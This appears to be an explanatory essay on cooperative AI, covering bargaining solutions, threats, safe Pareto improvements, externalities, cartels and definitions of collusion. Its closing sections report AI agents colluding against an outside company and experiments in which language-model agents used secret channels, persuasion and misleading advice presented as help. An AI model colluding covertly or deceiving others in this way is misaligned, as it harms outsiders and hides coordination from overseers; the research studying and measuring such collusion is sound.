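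In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) likewise expect AI agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They add that new kinds of markets would become possible if it were cheaper to learn preferences, verify identities and enforce contracts. In a talk on the same work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) explained that many transaction costs are labour costs, which AI could greatly reduce.

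If agents can lower the cost of making deals, some deadweight loss would disappear. Suppose a deal would create a surplus of 50 but costs 80 in lawyers' time. Nobody makes it now because the parties would lose 30 overall. If agents can do the same work for 1, the frontier moves outward and the parties can share a gain of 49.

Easy communication doesn't solve every bargaining problem, however. The buyer and seller in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can already exchange messages freely, and they still miss some worthwhile trades. Deals that need many people's consent have a similar problem. A developer may need the agreement of every homeowner on a street, and any one of them can hold out for more.

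Krier proposes that the homeowners privately state the least they would accept. Software then makes the developer a single offer with the same price for everyone. He argues that honesty would be their best strategy, since exaggerating could lose them the deal without raising their payment. But the owner with the highest minimum can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the project is worth 100 to the developer, nine owners would accept 5 each, and the tenth would accept 8. If all must agree, the common price has to be 8, for a total of 80. The tenth owner could claim to need 9, and the developer would still accept and pay 90. She would gain 1, but she risks losing the deal if she misjudges what the project is worth to the developer. Krier also suggests taxing owners on the price they claim, which would make exaggeration more costly.

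Enforcement is another limit. Krier accepts that courts must still make a haulage company pay if it breaks its agreement, and that governments can't credibly promise never to abuse their own power. He thinks public records of agents' deals would discourage such abuse, but this would only reduce the commitment problem, not remove it.

Some of the effort and expense of bargaining is useful. A reader replying to Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute website points out that the effort or money someone spends can show how much they want something. When an application takes an afternoon to write, people apply mainly for jobs they want and have some chance of getting. AI now lets them send tailored CVs almost everywhere, which the reader thinks has made it harder to match people with jobs.

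Suppose 100 people apply for 100 jobs, and an employer needs ten minutes to read each application. If everyone applies for five jobs, each employer spends about 50 minutes reading. If everyone applies for all 100, each employer spends almost 17 hours reading and learns nothing about who is keen. Employers can use AI to screen applications or interview applicants, but one reader expects an arms race whose overall benefit is uncertain. Another reader expects bottlenecks as bargaining increases, and doubts that suppliers will always find it worthwhile to negotiate with every consumer.

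Shahidi and colleagues also expect congestion and new ways for sellers to obscure prices. They regard the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

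## Choosing among the efficient outcomes

If the two cars can toss a weighted coin and hold each other to the result, they can move from the congested autobahn outcome to any pair of expected payoffs on the line from (5, 3) to (3, 5). All of these points are efficient, and none leaves either car worse off than before. But (5, 3) is best for the first car and (3, 5) is best for the second, so they still have to agree on how to weight the coin.

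### Weights and points on the frontier

A group can choose an efficient outcome by giving each agent's utility a weight and maximising the weighted sum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines this approach for agents who are too far apart to communicate. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can spend them on either person's goals. Alice's utility is the total number of units they spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so someone who spends *s* units on them adds √(2*s*) to his utility.

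If both spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. They could both do better, because Bob's last unit adds little to his own utility, while the first unit from Alice would add a lot.

Suppose instead that both maximise Alice's utility plus *w* times Bob's. Each then spends on Bob's goals until one more unit would add only 1/*w* to his utility, which happens at *w*²/2 units. Different values of *w* lead to different points on the frontier:

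| Weight on Bob (*w*) | Each spends on Bob's goals | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 14 | 2 |
| **1.58** | 1.25 | 12.5 | 3.16 |
| **2** | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| **2.24** | 2.5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| **3** | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

Only weights between about 1.58 and 2.24 leave both at least as well off as before. Equal weights would leave Bob with 2, less than he gets on his own.

We can also read the table from right to left. Suppose Alice and Bob move from their baseline to (11, 4), a point on the frontier, because it seems a sensible compromise. Raising Bob's utility slightly from there would lower Alice's by twice as much. By stopping there, they have treated a unit of Bob's utility as worth two of Alice's, even if they never thought about weights. Any direction of movement from the baseline therefore implies weights, which we can find from the slope of the frontier where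 the movement ends.

Alice and Bob must also use the same weights. If Alice sets *w* at 1 and Bob sets it at 3, she spends 0.5 units on his goals and he spends 4.5. Bob still gets 4, but Alice gets 10 instead of 11. Treutlein proves that agents with different weights always incur such a loss, provided that each agent's contribution to everyone's utility is separate from the others' and the limits of what each can contribute form a smooth curve.

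Some efficient points do not maximise any weighted sum. Without a coin, the two cars' congested outcome is efficient. Any weights that add up to 1 give it a score of 3, but they give at least one of (6, 2) and (2, 6) a score of 4 or more. The coin removes this problem by making the feasible set convex, which means that the set contains every mixture of any two of its outcomes. In 1953, Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved that if the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded, every point on the frontier either maximises a sum with positive weights on all the agents or is arbitrarily close to points that do. Spending all 15 units on Alice's goals is a point of the second kind, because any positive weight on Bob would divert something to him.

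However, weights don't always settle the choice. With the coin, the cars' frontier is a straight line. Every point on it scores the same under equal weights, and under any other weights the best point is one of the ends, where one car gets 2, less than it would get in the congestion.

Treutlein argues against fixing the weights in advance by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. In Treutlein's example, two players get (0, 0) without a deal and could also reach (−1, 3), (−3, −1) or (−4, 2). Both players' utilities have the same variance over the four outcomes, so scaling by variance gives them equal weights, and (−1, 3) has the highest sum. But the first player would lose by taking part, so they would refuse. Treutlein concludes that agents should choose a point on the frontier directly, and work out the weights from it afterwards if they need them.

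### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the baseline. In the deal between the monopolist and its buyers, a lump sum of *L* gives the seller a gain of *L* − 3,600 and the buyers a gain of 5,400 − *L*. These gains add to 1,800, so their product is largest when they are equal. The lump sum is then 4,500, and each side has 900 more than before. For the cars, Nash's solution is to toss a fair coin. For Alice and Bob, it is about (11.31, 3.84), the point that a weight of 1.92 on Bob would select.

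Nash's solution is the only one that meets four conditions. The outcome is efficient, it treats agents alike if their positions are alike, and it doesn't depend on the scale or zero point of anyone's utility. It also stays the same if the group loses options it would not have chosen. Because scale doesn't matter, the coin stays fair when the second car's payoffs are multiplied by ten. It would not stay fair if the cars maximised their average utility.

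Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky questioned the condition on lost options in 1975. Under their solution, every agent gets the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. In the monopoly deal, each side could hope for at most 1,800, so the lump sum is again 4,500. Now suppose a law caps the lump sum at 4,500. Nash's solution doesn't change, because the law rules out only payments that the two sides would not have chosen. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the seller can now hope for only 900, while the buyers can still hope for 1,800. The seller therefore gains half as much as the buyers, 600 against 1,200, and the lump sum falls to 4,200.

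Treutlein prefers Nash's solution, partly because it also emerges from Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining. The two sides take turns proposing a division, and each refusal carries some chance of ending the talks for good. If that chance is 10%, the side that proposes first gets 947 of the 1,800 and the other gets 853. If it is 1%, they get 905 and 895. The division approaches Nash's as the chance approaches zero.

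In larger groups, some members may do better by leaving. Treutlein gives an example in which three players get 3 each on their own, and Nash's solution gives them 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67. The third player gains the most while doing nothing for the other two, who could get 5 each by making a separate deal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem in this game.

### Threats and the baseline

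Since both solutions measure gains from the baseline, each side has a reason to try to change it. The monopolist could threaten to cut its output from 60 units to 40 and charge 100 if the talks fail. Its own profit would fall by 400, but the buyers' surplus would fall by 1,000. The buyers, in turn, could threaten a boycott, which would cost them 1,800 and the seller 3,600. If the other side believes the threat, Nash's solution changes as follows:

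| If the talks fail | Seller gets | Buyers get | Lump sum in the deal | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller makes 60 units as before** | 3,600 | 1,800 | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| **Seller cuts output to 40** | 3,200 | 800 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| **Buyers boycott the seller** | 0 | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |

A threat helps the side that makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. The seller would gain nothing by threatening to close down, because closing would have the same effect as a boycott.

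All three deals leave both sides at least as well off as under the ordinary monopoly, so here the threats affect only the division of the gain. Treutlein describes a game in which a threat does more harm. Two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 3 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 2. The second player can also punish the first. When the first player defects, punishing instead of defecting lowers the second player's payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6, to (−3, 2). Nash's solution is (4, 4) when measured from (3, 3) but (2.5, 4.75) when measured from (−3, 2), so a first player who gives in to the threat gets less than the 3 it would get if both defected.

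Whether giving in is cooperation depends on which of these baselines we use. Both players gain relative to (−3, 2), but relative to (3, 3) one gains at the other's expense. The only purpose of the punishment is to improve the second player's deal, so that player would have no reason to carry it out if no deal were possible. It therefore seems reasonable to use as the baseline what the agents would do if they could not bargain at all. By this test, the first player's concession is not cooperation, but the buyers who pay 4,800 are cooperating, though on worse terms than without the threat. In Fearon's territorial dispute, war is the right baseline if the states would fight when no settlement was available.

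Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and so should not use the threatened outcome as the baseline for measuring their gains. If the second player knows that the first will refuse, it has no reason to make the threat. But if the second player has already bound itself to punish a refusal, refusing leaves the first player with −3 instead of 2.5.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

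Agents can also lose the gain without threatening each other, because each insists on a division that it considers fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem with a lopsided version of the game about two friends and a concert. If both go to hear Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both go to hear Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they go to different concerts, they get nothing. Several impartial rules for choosing a concert lead to different answers:

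| Rule | Outcome | Payoffs | Same outcome if we rescale one friend's utility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | Bach | 4, 1 | No |
| **Highest payoff for the worse-off friend** | Stravinsky | 2, 2 | No |
| **Nash** | Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | Yes |
| **Kalai-Smorodinsky** | Fair coin | 3, 1.5 | Yes |

All of these outcomes are efficient, but if one friend tries to maximise the total while the other tries to help whoever is worse off, they go to different concerts and both get nothing. In the original game, where the friends' positions are symmetrical, every impartial rule permits tossing a fair coin, so they need not disagree in this way.

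Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple learning agents in this game and three others, then tested each agent with new partners. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a similar game about collecting coins, there is only one obvious way to cooperate, and agents from separate training runs usually managed it. In the two lopsided games, agents did somewhat worse with new partners even if both followed the same rule, and much worse if they followed different ones. In one of these games, some agents treated a partner that followed a different fair rule as a cheat and punished it.

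The researchers then built agents that accept several rules. Each agent starts with one rule and picks again at random if its partner seems to be following another acceptable rule. Pairs of these agents came close to the frontier whenever they shared at least one rule. This was easier than it would often be in practice, because the agents knew each other's rewards and the researchers supplied the list of rules.

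Flexible agents are also easy to exploit. Suppose one friend's agent accepts only Bach and the other's accepts either concert. The friends will always hear Bach, for payoffs of 4 and 1. If both agents were flexible and settled on each concert equally often, the friends would average 3 and 1.5. The first friend therefore prefers a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible. The second friend has the same incentive, since an agent that accepts only Stravinsky would raise her payoff from 1.5 to 2. If both choose stubborn agents, they get nothing.

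Torges points out that if one side visibly commits first, the other does best to go along, so AI developers who release their systems one after another may avoid the problem. Repeated encounters could make the problem worse, because a side may give up a gain now in the hope of a better division later.

The division matters less when extra resources quickly lose their value. Suppose an agent's utility is the natural logarithm of its resources. It has 100 units without a deal, and a deal would create a billion to share. Getting 90% of the billion instead of half would raise its utility by about 0.6, while losing the deal would lower it by at least 15. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where reaching an agreement matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share. The size of each share matters more when agents divide a concert season.

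### Safe Pareto improvements

In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which let agents gain without first agreeing on how they would otherwise have played or how to divide the surplus. A safe Pareto improvement changes a game by replacing every outcome the players might have reached with one that is no worse for any of them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes the original scheme, in which the players are principals who send delegates to act for them and can change the delegates' instructions.

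For example, suppose two states send automated fleets to a disputed strait. Each fleet can insist on control or yield, and can come armed or unarmed. If both are armed, the payoffs are:

| | Second fleet insists | Second fleet yields |
|---|---|---|
| **First fleet insists** | −10, −10 | 5, 0 |
| **First fleet yields** | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |

If both are unarmed, the payoffs are the same, except that each state loses only 3 when both fleets insist. If only one fleet is armed, its state gets 6 and the other gets −4, whatever else the fleets do. A state therefore always does better if its fleet comes armed and yields than if it comes unarmed, so both fleets arm if their instructions reflect the states' true interests.

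The states instead agree to send both fleets unarmed, with instructions to treat an unarmed clash as if it were worth −10. The fleets now face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. If both insist, each state loses 3 instead of 10. In the other three cases, nothing changes. The states can accept this even if each is sure the other would have yielded.

The false value of −10 is essential. Suppose the fleets play the equilibrium in which both choose at random. If a clash has a payoff of −10, each fleet insists 23% of the time and the states' average payoff is 1.54. If the states disarm the fleets and tell them that the payoff is now −3, each insists half the time. Clashes rise from about 5% of encounters to 25%, and the states' average falls to 1. If the states disarm the fleets but give them the false value, the fleets still insist only 23% of the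 time, and the average rises from 1.54 to 1.91.

The argument assumes that the delegates never choose an action when a different action would be better for them whatever the other delegate does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels or scales. The states must also be able to verify that the fleets follow the false instructions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think such verification is infeasible when the decisions happen in the minds of people with a stake in the outcome.

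They propose a "token game" instead, in which the players write down moves that have no effect in themselves. The players commit in advance to what they will really do after each pair of written moves, so a court or an observer can check afterwards whether they complied. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let the players make payments as well. In their version of the game of chicken, each player can dare or swerve, and the second can also concede, which pays 8 to the first player and 0 to the second. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so without an agreement nobody concedes. The players could commit to the following:

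| Written moves | Payoffs without the commitment | What the players really do | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare, dare** | −9, −9 | Both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| **Dare, swerve** | 5, 1 | Second concedes, first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| **Swerve, dare** | 1, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Swerve, swerve** | 3, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 4 | 4, 4 |

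Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the incentives stay the same. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, both expect 5, but no single deal can give them both 5 because their payoffs can total at most 8. Neither loses by accepting the token game, though, and both gain if those expectations turn out to be wrong. They can't also replace the disastrous outcome in the first row with (4, 4), because daring would then be safer and they might play differently.

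If the second player cannot concede, no outcome totals more than 6, and payments between the players don't help. They can still sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare" and nothing otherwise. Whatever they write, they actually take an outcome that totals 6, then use payments to give each player the payoff their written moves would have produced. After a double dare, this leaves 24 for the contract holder. If each player dares one time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the contract is worth 24 ÷ 36, or two-thirds, to the outsider. Selling it at that price raises the players' average total from 5⅓ to the maximum of 6. The sale must not affect how they play, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest keeping the price hidden until afterwards.

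They also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made safe improvements much more common and much larger, especially when combined with token games. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* constructs programs that renegotiate whenever their default choices would lead to an inefficient result. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) suggests using safe improvements to compare auctions and other mechanisms that have several equilibria.

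A safe improvement may still fall well short of the frontier, as (−2, −2) does. Many games also have several safe improvements that favour different players, who must then bargain over which one to use. In the random games, payments tended to make this bargaining harder, because they let the players shift gains from one to another. If the players can't agree, they return to the original game with all its risks.

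### Agents who disagree about the facts

So far, the weights have been fixed. In 2017, Andrew Critch showed that they have to change over time if a single system acts for parties who make different predictions. Suppose Anna and Ben own a farm and must agree now on how its automated manager will divide 100 at the end of the summer. Anna puts the chance of a wet summer at 80%, and Ben puts it at 20%. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their share.

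Anna and Ben could split the money equally whatever the weather, but each expects to do better if Anna gets 80 after a wet summer and 20 after a dry one, with Ben getting the rest. Based on their own predictions, each values this arrangement as much as a certain payment of about 61.

To see why this happens in general, let *P*₁(*h*) and *P*₂(*h*) be the probabilities that the two parties gave in advance to a series of events *h*, and let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be their initial weights. An efficient policy maximises the weighted sum of the utilities they expect, and each party calculates its own expectation with its own probabilities. Once *h* has happened, the policy must therefore maximise

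*w*₁*P*₁(*h*)*u*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂(*h*)*u*₂.

Each party's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. If Anna and Ben start with equal weights and each repeat their own predictions every year, the ratio of Anna's weight to Ben's is 4 to 1 after one wet summer and 64 to 1 after three consecutive wet summers. Ben would then get only about 1.54 out of 100, and he would want to reopen the agreement. The owners therefore need a way to bind themselves to it, as the cars do after the coin toss.

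The owners may also be better off only according to their own predictions. If the true chance of a wet summer is 50%, the arrangement is worth only as much to each owner as a certain payment of 40, so both would have done better to split the money equally.

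## Why cooperation is relative to a set of agents

Anna and Ben's contract affects only the two of them, but many agreements also affect people who had no part in making them. Economists call these effects externalities. An agreement can make all its parties better off while helping or harming other people, so whether it counts as cooperation depends on which people we include. We can call the parties insiders and anyone else affected by the agreement outsiders.

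### Two agreements in one market

Suppose two rival sellers share the market in which demand is *P* = 140 − *Q* and each unit costs 20 to make. If one seller makes *q* units and the other makes *r*, the other's profit is *r*(120 − *q* − *r*), which is highest when *r* = (120 − *q*) ÷ 2. In equilibrium, each makes 40 units. The price is 60, and each seller's profit is 40 × 40 = 1,600. Buyers have a surplus of ½ × 80² = 3,200, and the deadweight loss is ½ × 40² = 800.

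The sellers then agree to produce only 30 units each, the same total as a monopolist would produce. The price rises to 80 and each seller earns 1,800, a gain of 200. The buyers' surplus falls by 1,400, to 1,800. The sellers together gain only 400 of this, so the deadweight loss rises by 1,000, to 1,800.

For the sellers, this is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. If one makes 40 units while the other keeps to 30, the first earns 2,000 and the second 1,500. Each would earn more by making 40 than 30 whichever amount the other made, but both prefer 30 each to 40 each.

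Suppose instead that a single supplier makes the good for 20 and sells it to a single retailer at a wholesale price *w*. The retailer has no other costs, so it orders (140 − *w*) ÷ 2 units. The supplier's profit is (*w* − 20)(140 − *w*) ÷ 2, which is highest at *w* = 80, so the supplier sets that price. The retailer then orders 30 units and charges 110 for each. The supplier earns 60 × 30 = 1,800 and the retailer earns 30 × 30 = 900.

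Each firm ignores what its price costs the other. If the retailer sold one more unit, the supplier would earn another 60, but the retailer would have to lower its price and would receive none of that 60. If the firms act together, they sell 60 units at 80 and earn 3,600 in total, compared with 2,700 before. They can divide the extra 900 so that both gain. The buyers' surplus also rises, from 450 to 1,800.

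| | Output | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals compete** | 80 | 60 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 800 |
| **Rivals agree** | 60 | 80 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| **Supplier and retailer apart** | 30 | 110 | 2,700 | 450 | 4,050 |
| **Supplier and retailer together** | 60 | 80 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Both agreements lead to 60 units at a price of 80, and both benefit everyone who signs them. The externality is −1,400 for the rivals' agreement and +1,350 for the one between supplier and retailer. After adding the insiders' gain, the rivals' agreement lowers total surplus by 1,000, while the other raises it by 2,250.

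Breaking up the rivals' cartel would not be a Pareto improvement either, because the sellers would lose 400. The buyers could pay the sellers between 400 and 1,400 to compete again, which would leave everyone better off than under the cartel. But each buyer would prefer the others to pay, as in the common-pot game. The payments would also give sellers elsewhere a reason to form cartels.

### Why removing one obstacle can increase waste

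The rivals overcame an obstacle to cooperation, and the market became more wasteful. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained such cases with their general theory of the second best. An efficient outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. If one of them can't be met, meeting another may make the outcome worse.

The sellers in this market ignore what buyers lose when output falls, so they produce too little. Each seller also ignores what its rival loses when it produces more, so together they produce more than a monopolist would. These two effects partly cancel out, and the cartel removes only the second. The supplier and retailer reduce output both by ignoring each other and by ignoring the buyers, so removing either effect helps.

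We can reverse both verdicts by adding another externality. Suppose that making each unit creates smoke that does 80 worth of harm to neighbours. Each unit then costs society 100, so the best output is 40. Compared with having no agreement, the effects are:

| | Insiders | Buyers | Neighbours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rivals agree** | +400 | −1,400 | +1,600 | +600 |
| **Supplier and retailer join** | +900 | +1,350 | −2,400 | −150 |

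If we count only the firms and their buyers, the cartel is wasteful and the other agreement is beneficial, but both judgements reverse if we also count the neighbours.

### Larger groups have fewer improvements

Suppose that no available alternative would make everyone in a group *S* strictly better off. Then none would make everyone in a larger group containing *S* strictly better off, because any alternative that did so would also make everyone in *S* strictly better off.

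As we add people, the list of changes that benefit everyone can only shrink or stay the same. Suppose the rivals always divide their output equally. They both earn more at any total output between 40 and 80 units than they do at 80. Buyers gain only if output rises above 80, so once we include them, no change in output benefits everyone.

The supplier and retailer can both gain from any output between 30 and 90 if they share the extra profit. Buyers also gain from any output above 30, so including them doesn't rule out any of these outputs. But if we include the neighbours who breathe the smoke, no change in output benefits everyone.

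The result holds for changes that make everyone strictly better off, but not for Pareto improvements in general, which may leave some people unaffected. Suppose a factory's owners can put its chimney on either side of the site at the same cost, and only one side is near houses. Moving the chimney away from the houses doesn't benefit the owners, but it is a Pareto improvement if we include the residents.

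The available alternatives must also stay the same as the group grows. If the sellers can only choose how much to make, they can't both improve on the cartel. If buyers can also pay them a lump sum to make more, both sellers can do better. So bringing buyers into the negotiation can create new improvements, but merely counting their gains and losses can't create any that make everyone strictly better off.

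The same behaviour can therefore count as two different kinds of failure. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome below the Pareto frontier when agents' interests partly overlap, and collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. If two sellers' pricing agents compete, the outcome is below the sellers' frontier, which makes it conflict if we count only the sellers. If the agents stop competing, they collude. In ordinary markets, as Hammond and colleagues point out, efficiency comes from competition rather than cooperation, so the sellers' conflict protects the buyers.

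### Who counts and who decides

A group cannot use the Pareto test to decide who its members are. A unanimous vote couldn't decide this either, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

Buyers are a relatively easy case, because they already exist and we can measure their losses in money. Even so, authorities may disagree about how to weigh those losses against the firms' gains. Suppose the two rivals merge, which lowers their cost per unit from 20 to 8. The merged firm makes 66 units and sells them at 74. Its profit is 4,356, which is 1,156 more than the rivals earned together, but the buyers' surplus falls by 1,022, to 2,178. An authority that counts everyone's money equally would allow the merger, and one that counts only buyers would block it.

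Future people can't sign, refuse or pay to improve an agreement that affects them. Suppose fishing firms agree to catch less so that they can charge more. Today's buyers lose, but the agreement may leave enough fish for later generations. People might call it a cartel if they count only today's buyers and a conservation agreement if they also count those generations.

It may also be impossible to say that a particular future person gains. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that a policy with large effects changes which people meet and which children they have. After a few generations, the people who live beside a well-stocked lake may be different from those who would have lived beside an empty one. To judge whether someone is better off, we usually compare that person's life in two outcomes, which we can't do if the person exists in only one. A welfare function could still rank the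 outcomes, but it would need a rule for comparing populations with different members.

Animals are hard to include for another reason. If fish belong to the set, every catch makes some of them worse off, so fishing is never a Pareto improvement over leaving them alone. The people who fish could not compensate the fish or get them to agree to a payment. People can give animals' interests some weight when choosing between policies, but a rule requiring every member's consent would end fishing.

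Treating an AI system as an agent can help predict its behaviour without showing that it can benefit from anything. For example, an economist predicting prices may treat a pricing program as an agent that prefers higher profits. As Sourbut and colleagues noted, though, its utility may describe only its behaviour. If the program has no interests of its own, counting both its utility and its owner's profit counts the same gain twice. If it does have interests, leaving it out of the set of agents could be as serious a mistake as leaving out the buyers.

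AI systems can be copied, so if a group gives equal weight to every system, an owner can gain influence by running more of them. If each person and each system has a weight of 1, one person would have half the total weight alongside a single system, but only 1% alongside 99 copies.

Insiders usually decide whether to make an agreement, while legislatures and courts decide which outsiders can stop it. Legislatures and courts could give outsiders a veto or merely require that someone weigh their losses. Vetoes protect people from being sacrificed for others, but they also protect existing harmful arrangements. With a veto, the cartel's members could block any attempt to break it up. Weighing losses would make it possible to break up the cartel, but also to harm a few people whenever enough others gained.

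### Coalitions that break away

Even when everyone agrees who is in the group, some members may do better by leaving together. A coalition is any subset of the group, including a single member or the whole group. An outcome is in the core if no coalition could make all its members better off by acting on its own.

Sometimes the core is empty. Suppose three people divide 300 by majority vote. If each gets 100, any two of them can vote to take 150 each. The third, who now gets nothing, can offer one of them 200 and keep 100, so both gain. The person they leave out can then make a new offer.

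This happens with every division. At least one person gets something, so the other two get less than 300 between them. Those two are a majority, so they can take the full 300 and divide it so that each gets more than before. The same argument works for any larger group, because everyone except one person is still a majority.

Any division of the whole 300 is efficient, but that doesn't make it stable. If the vote had to be unanimous and everyone got nothing without an agreement, every such division would be in the core. Two people could also stop the cycle by signing a binding contract for a majority division before the third could make an offer, but the third person would then get nothing.

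Externalities make the core harder to define, because what a coalition can get may depend on what outsiders do. A cartel can harm its own members and help a competitor. Suppose the original market has three rival sellers, each making 30 units and earning 900. If two of them merge, the market has two sellers again, who earn 1,600 each. The merged pair get 800 each, 100 less than before, while the third seller gains 700.

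If all three join, they make 60 units and earn 1,200 each. A member who leaves would earn 1,600 if the other two stayed together, but only 900 if they competed with each other. Whether the full cartel is in the core depends on which response we assume. The other two would each earn 900 by competing but only 800 by staying together, so their threat to split up is credible. A member who expects them to split up does better to stay and earn 1,200.

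### Definitions of collusion

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of collusion for learning agents, which requires only that the colluders benefit at others' expense. In everyday use, collusion suggests a secret and deliberate agreement. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2023 definition leaves out secrecy and intention because the harm can occur without them.

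The setting is a game in which agents act over several rounds and see only part of the situation. A joint policy, *π*, specifies how every agent acts on what it has observed. Let *C* be a group of at least two colluders and *V* a separate group of at least one victim. A policy *π*′ is weakly collusive relative to *π* if

*Uⱼ*(*π*′) > *Uⱼ*(*π*) for every *j* in *C*, and *Uᵢ*(*π*′) < *Uᵢ*(*π*) for every *i* in *V*,

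where *U* is an agent's utility. It is strongly collusive if *π* and *π*′ are also both Nash equilibria.

If the two rival sellers meet only once, their cartel is weakly collusive against the buyers. It isn't strongly collusive, because a seller whose rival makes 30 units could make 45 and earn 2,025 instead of 1,800. If they meet repeatedly, they can threaten to go back to 40 units each after any breach. A seller then keeps to the agreement if

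1,800 ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 2,025 + 1,600*δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*),

where *δ* is again the weight on the next round. This holds when *δ* is at least 9/17, or about 0.53, and the cartel is then strongly collusive.

The weak definition covers many ordinary acts. For example, two friends who share a taxi instead of taking one each are weakly collusive against the driver who loses a fare. We can use the definition to identify who gains and who loses, but not to decide which losses are wrongful.

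Rose and colleagues object that this definition depends on the agents' utilities, although language models may not have coherent ones. They also object that it gives agents fixed roles as colluders or victims and doesn't require communication. The first objection matters less for pricing agents, because we can use their owners' profits instead. It matters more when agents harm someone without any obvious benefit to themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had worked together against an outside company that July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

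Rose and colleagues prefer a definition in which a group colludes if its members have communicated and then all take an action that an outside party considers harmful. Communication can be indirect, such as watching what other members did earlier. Ideally, they would also require that the communication caused the action, but testing this would mean rerunning events without the communication. Their definition avoids the problem of utility by relying on the outside party's judgement, so whether a group counts as colluding depends on whose harm that party considers.

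### Measuring collusion by regret

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion among agents that are supposed to work toward a shared goal. They call a coalition Δ-collusive if its actions leave the whole group's score at least Δ below a reference score. Formally, the reference is the best possible score, but in practice they use the score the agents achieve in normal operation. Measured against the best possible score, the competing sellers would be 800 short even without coordinating.

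If we use total surplus as the score and the outcome without an agreement as the reference, this definition and the weak one from Foxabbott and colleagues can disagree:

| | Weakly collusive? | Does total surplus fall? |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals agree** | Yes, against buyers | Yes, by 1,000 |
| **Supplier and retailer join** | No | No, it rises by 2,250 |
| **Rivals agree, with smoke** | Yes, against buyers | No, it rises by 600 |
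| **Supplier and retailer join, with smoke** | Yes, against neighbours | Yes, by 150 |

Nakamura and colleagues also measure who benefits. An agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own action. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret inside it. If two colluders have regrets of 1 and 3, and two other agents have regrets of 4 and 6, the advantage is 5 − 2 = 3.

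This measure suits teams that divide up tasks, but it would not detect the sellers' cartel. Each cartel member has a regret of 225, because it could earn 2,025 by breaking the agreement. Competing sellers have no regret, since each is making its best response. Buyers have no regret in either case if they buy the best quantity at the going price. The coalition advantage therefore falls from 0 to −225, even though each seller gains 200 at the buyers' expense.

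In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 language models, comparing teams in which two agents had a secret channel with teams that had only a public one. When the agents were not told to collude, the coalition advantage rose in 11 models. A language model also scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, and that score rose by at least one point in only two models. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, and the conversation score rose by at least one point in the same number.

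The count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence by itself, because a fair coin would land heads at least that often about a third of the time. The count of 15 is much stronger evidence, since a coin would reach it only about 1% of the time, but those agents had been told to favour themselves. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. In their example of an unprompted secret message, one agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work, a message that a manager might welcome on the public channel.

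Agents often didn't do what they said they would. Some planned to collude but didn't act on the plan, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Other coalitions wanted to collude but coordinated badly. When colluders in a software team claimed authority or offered favours to influence their colleagues, they sometimes all went for the same attractive task, and their regret rose to as much as 2.77 times its level without persuasion. Misleading advice presented as help worked more consistently.

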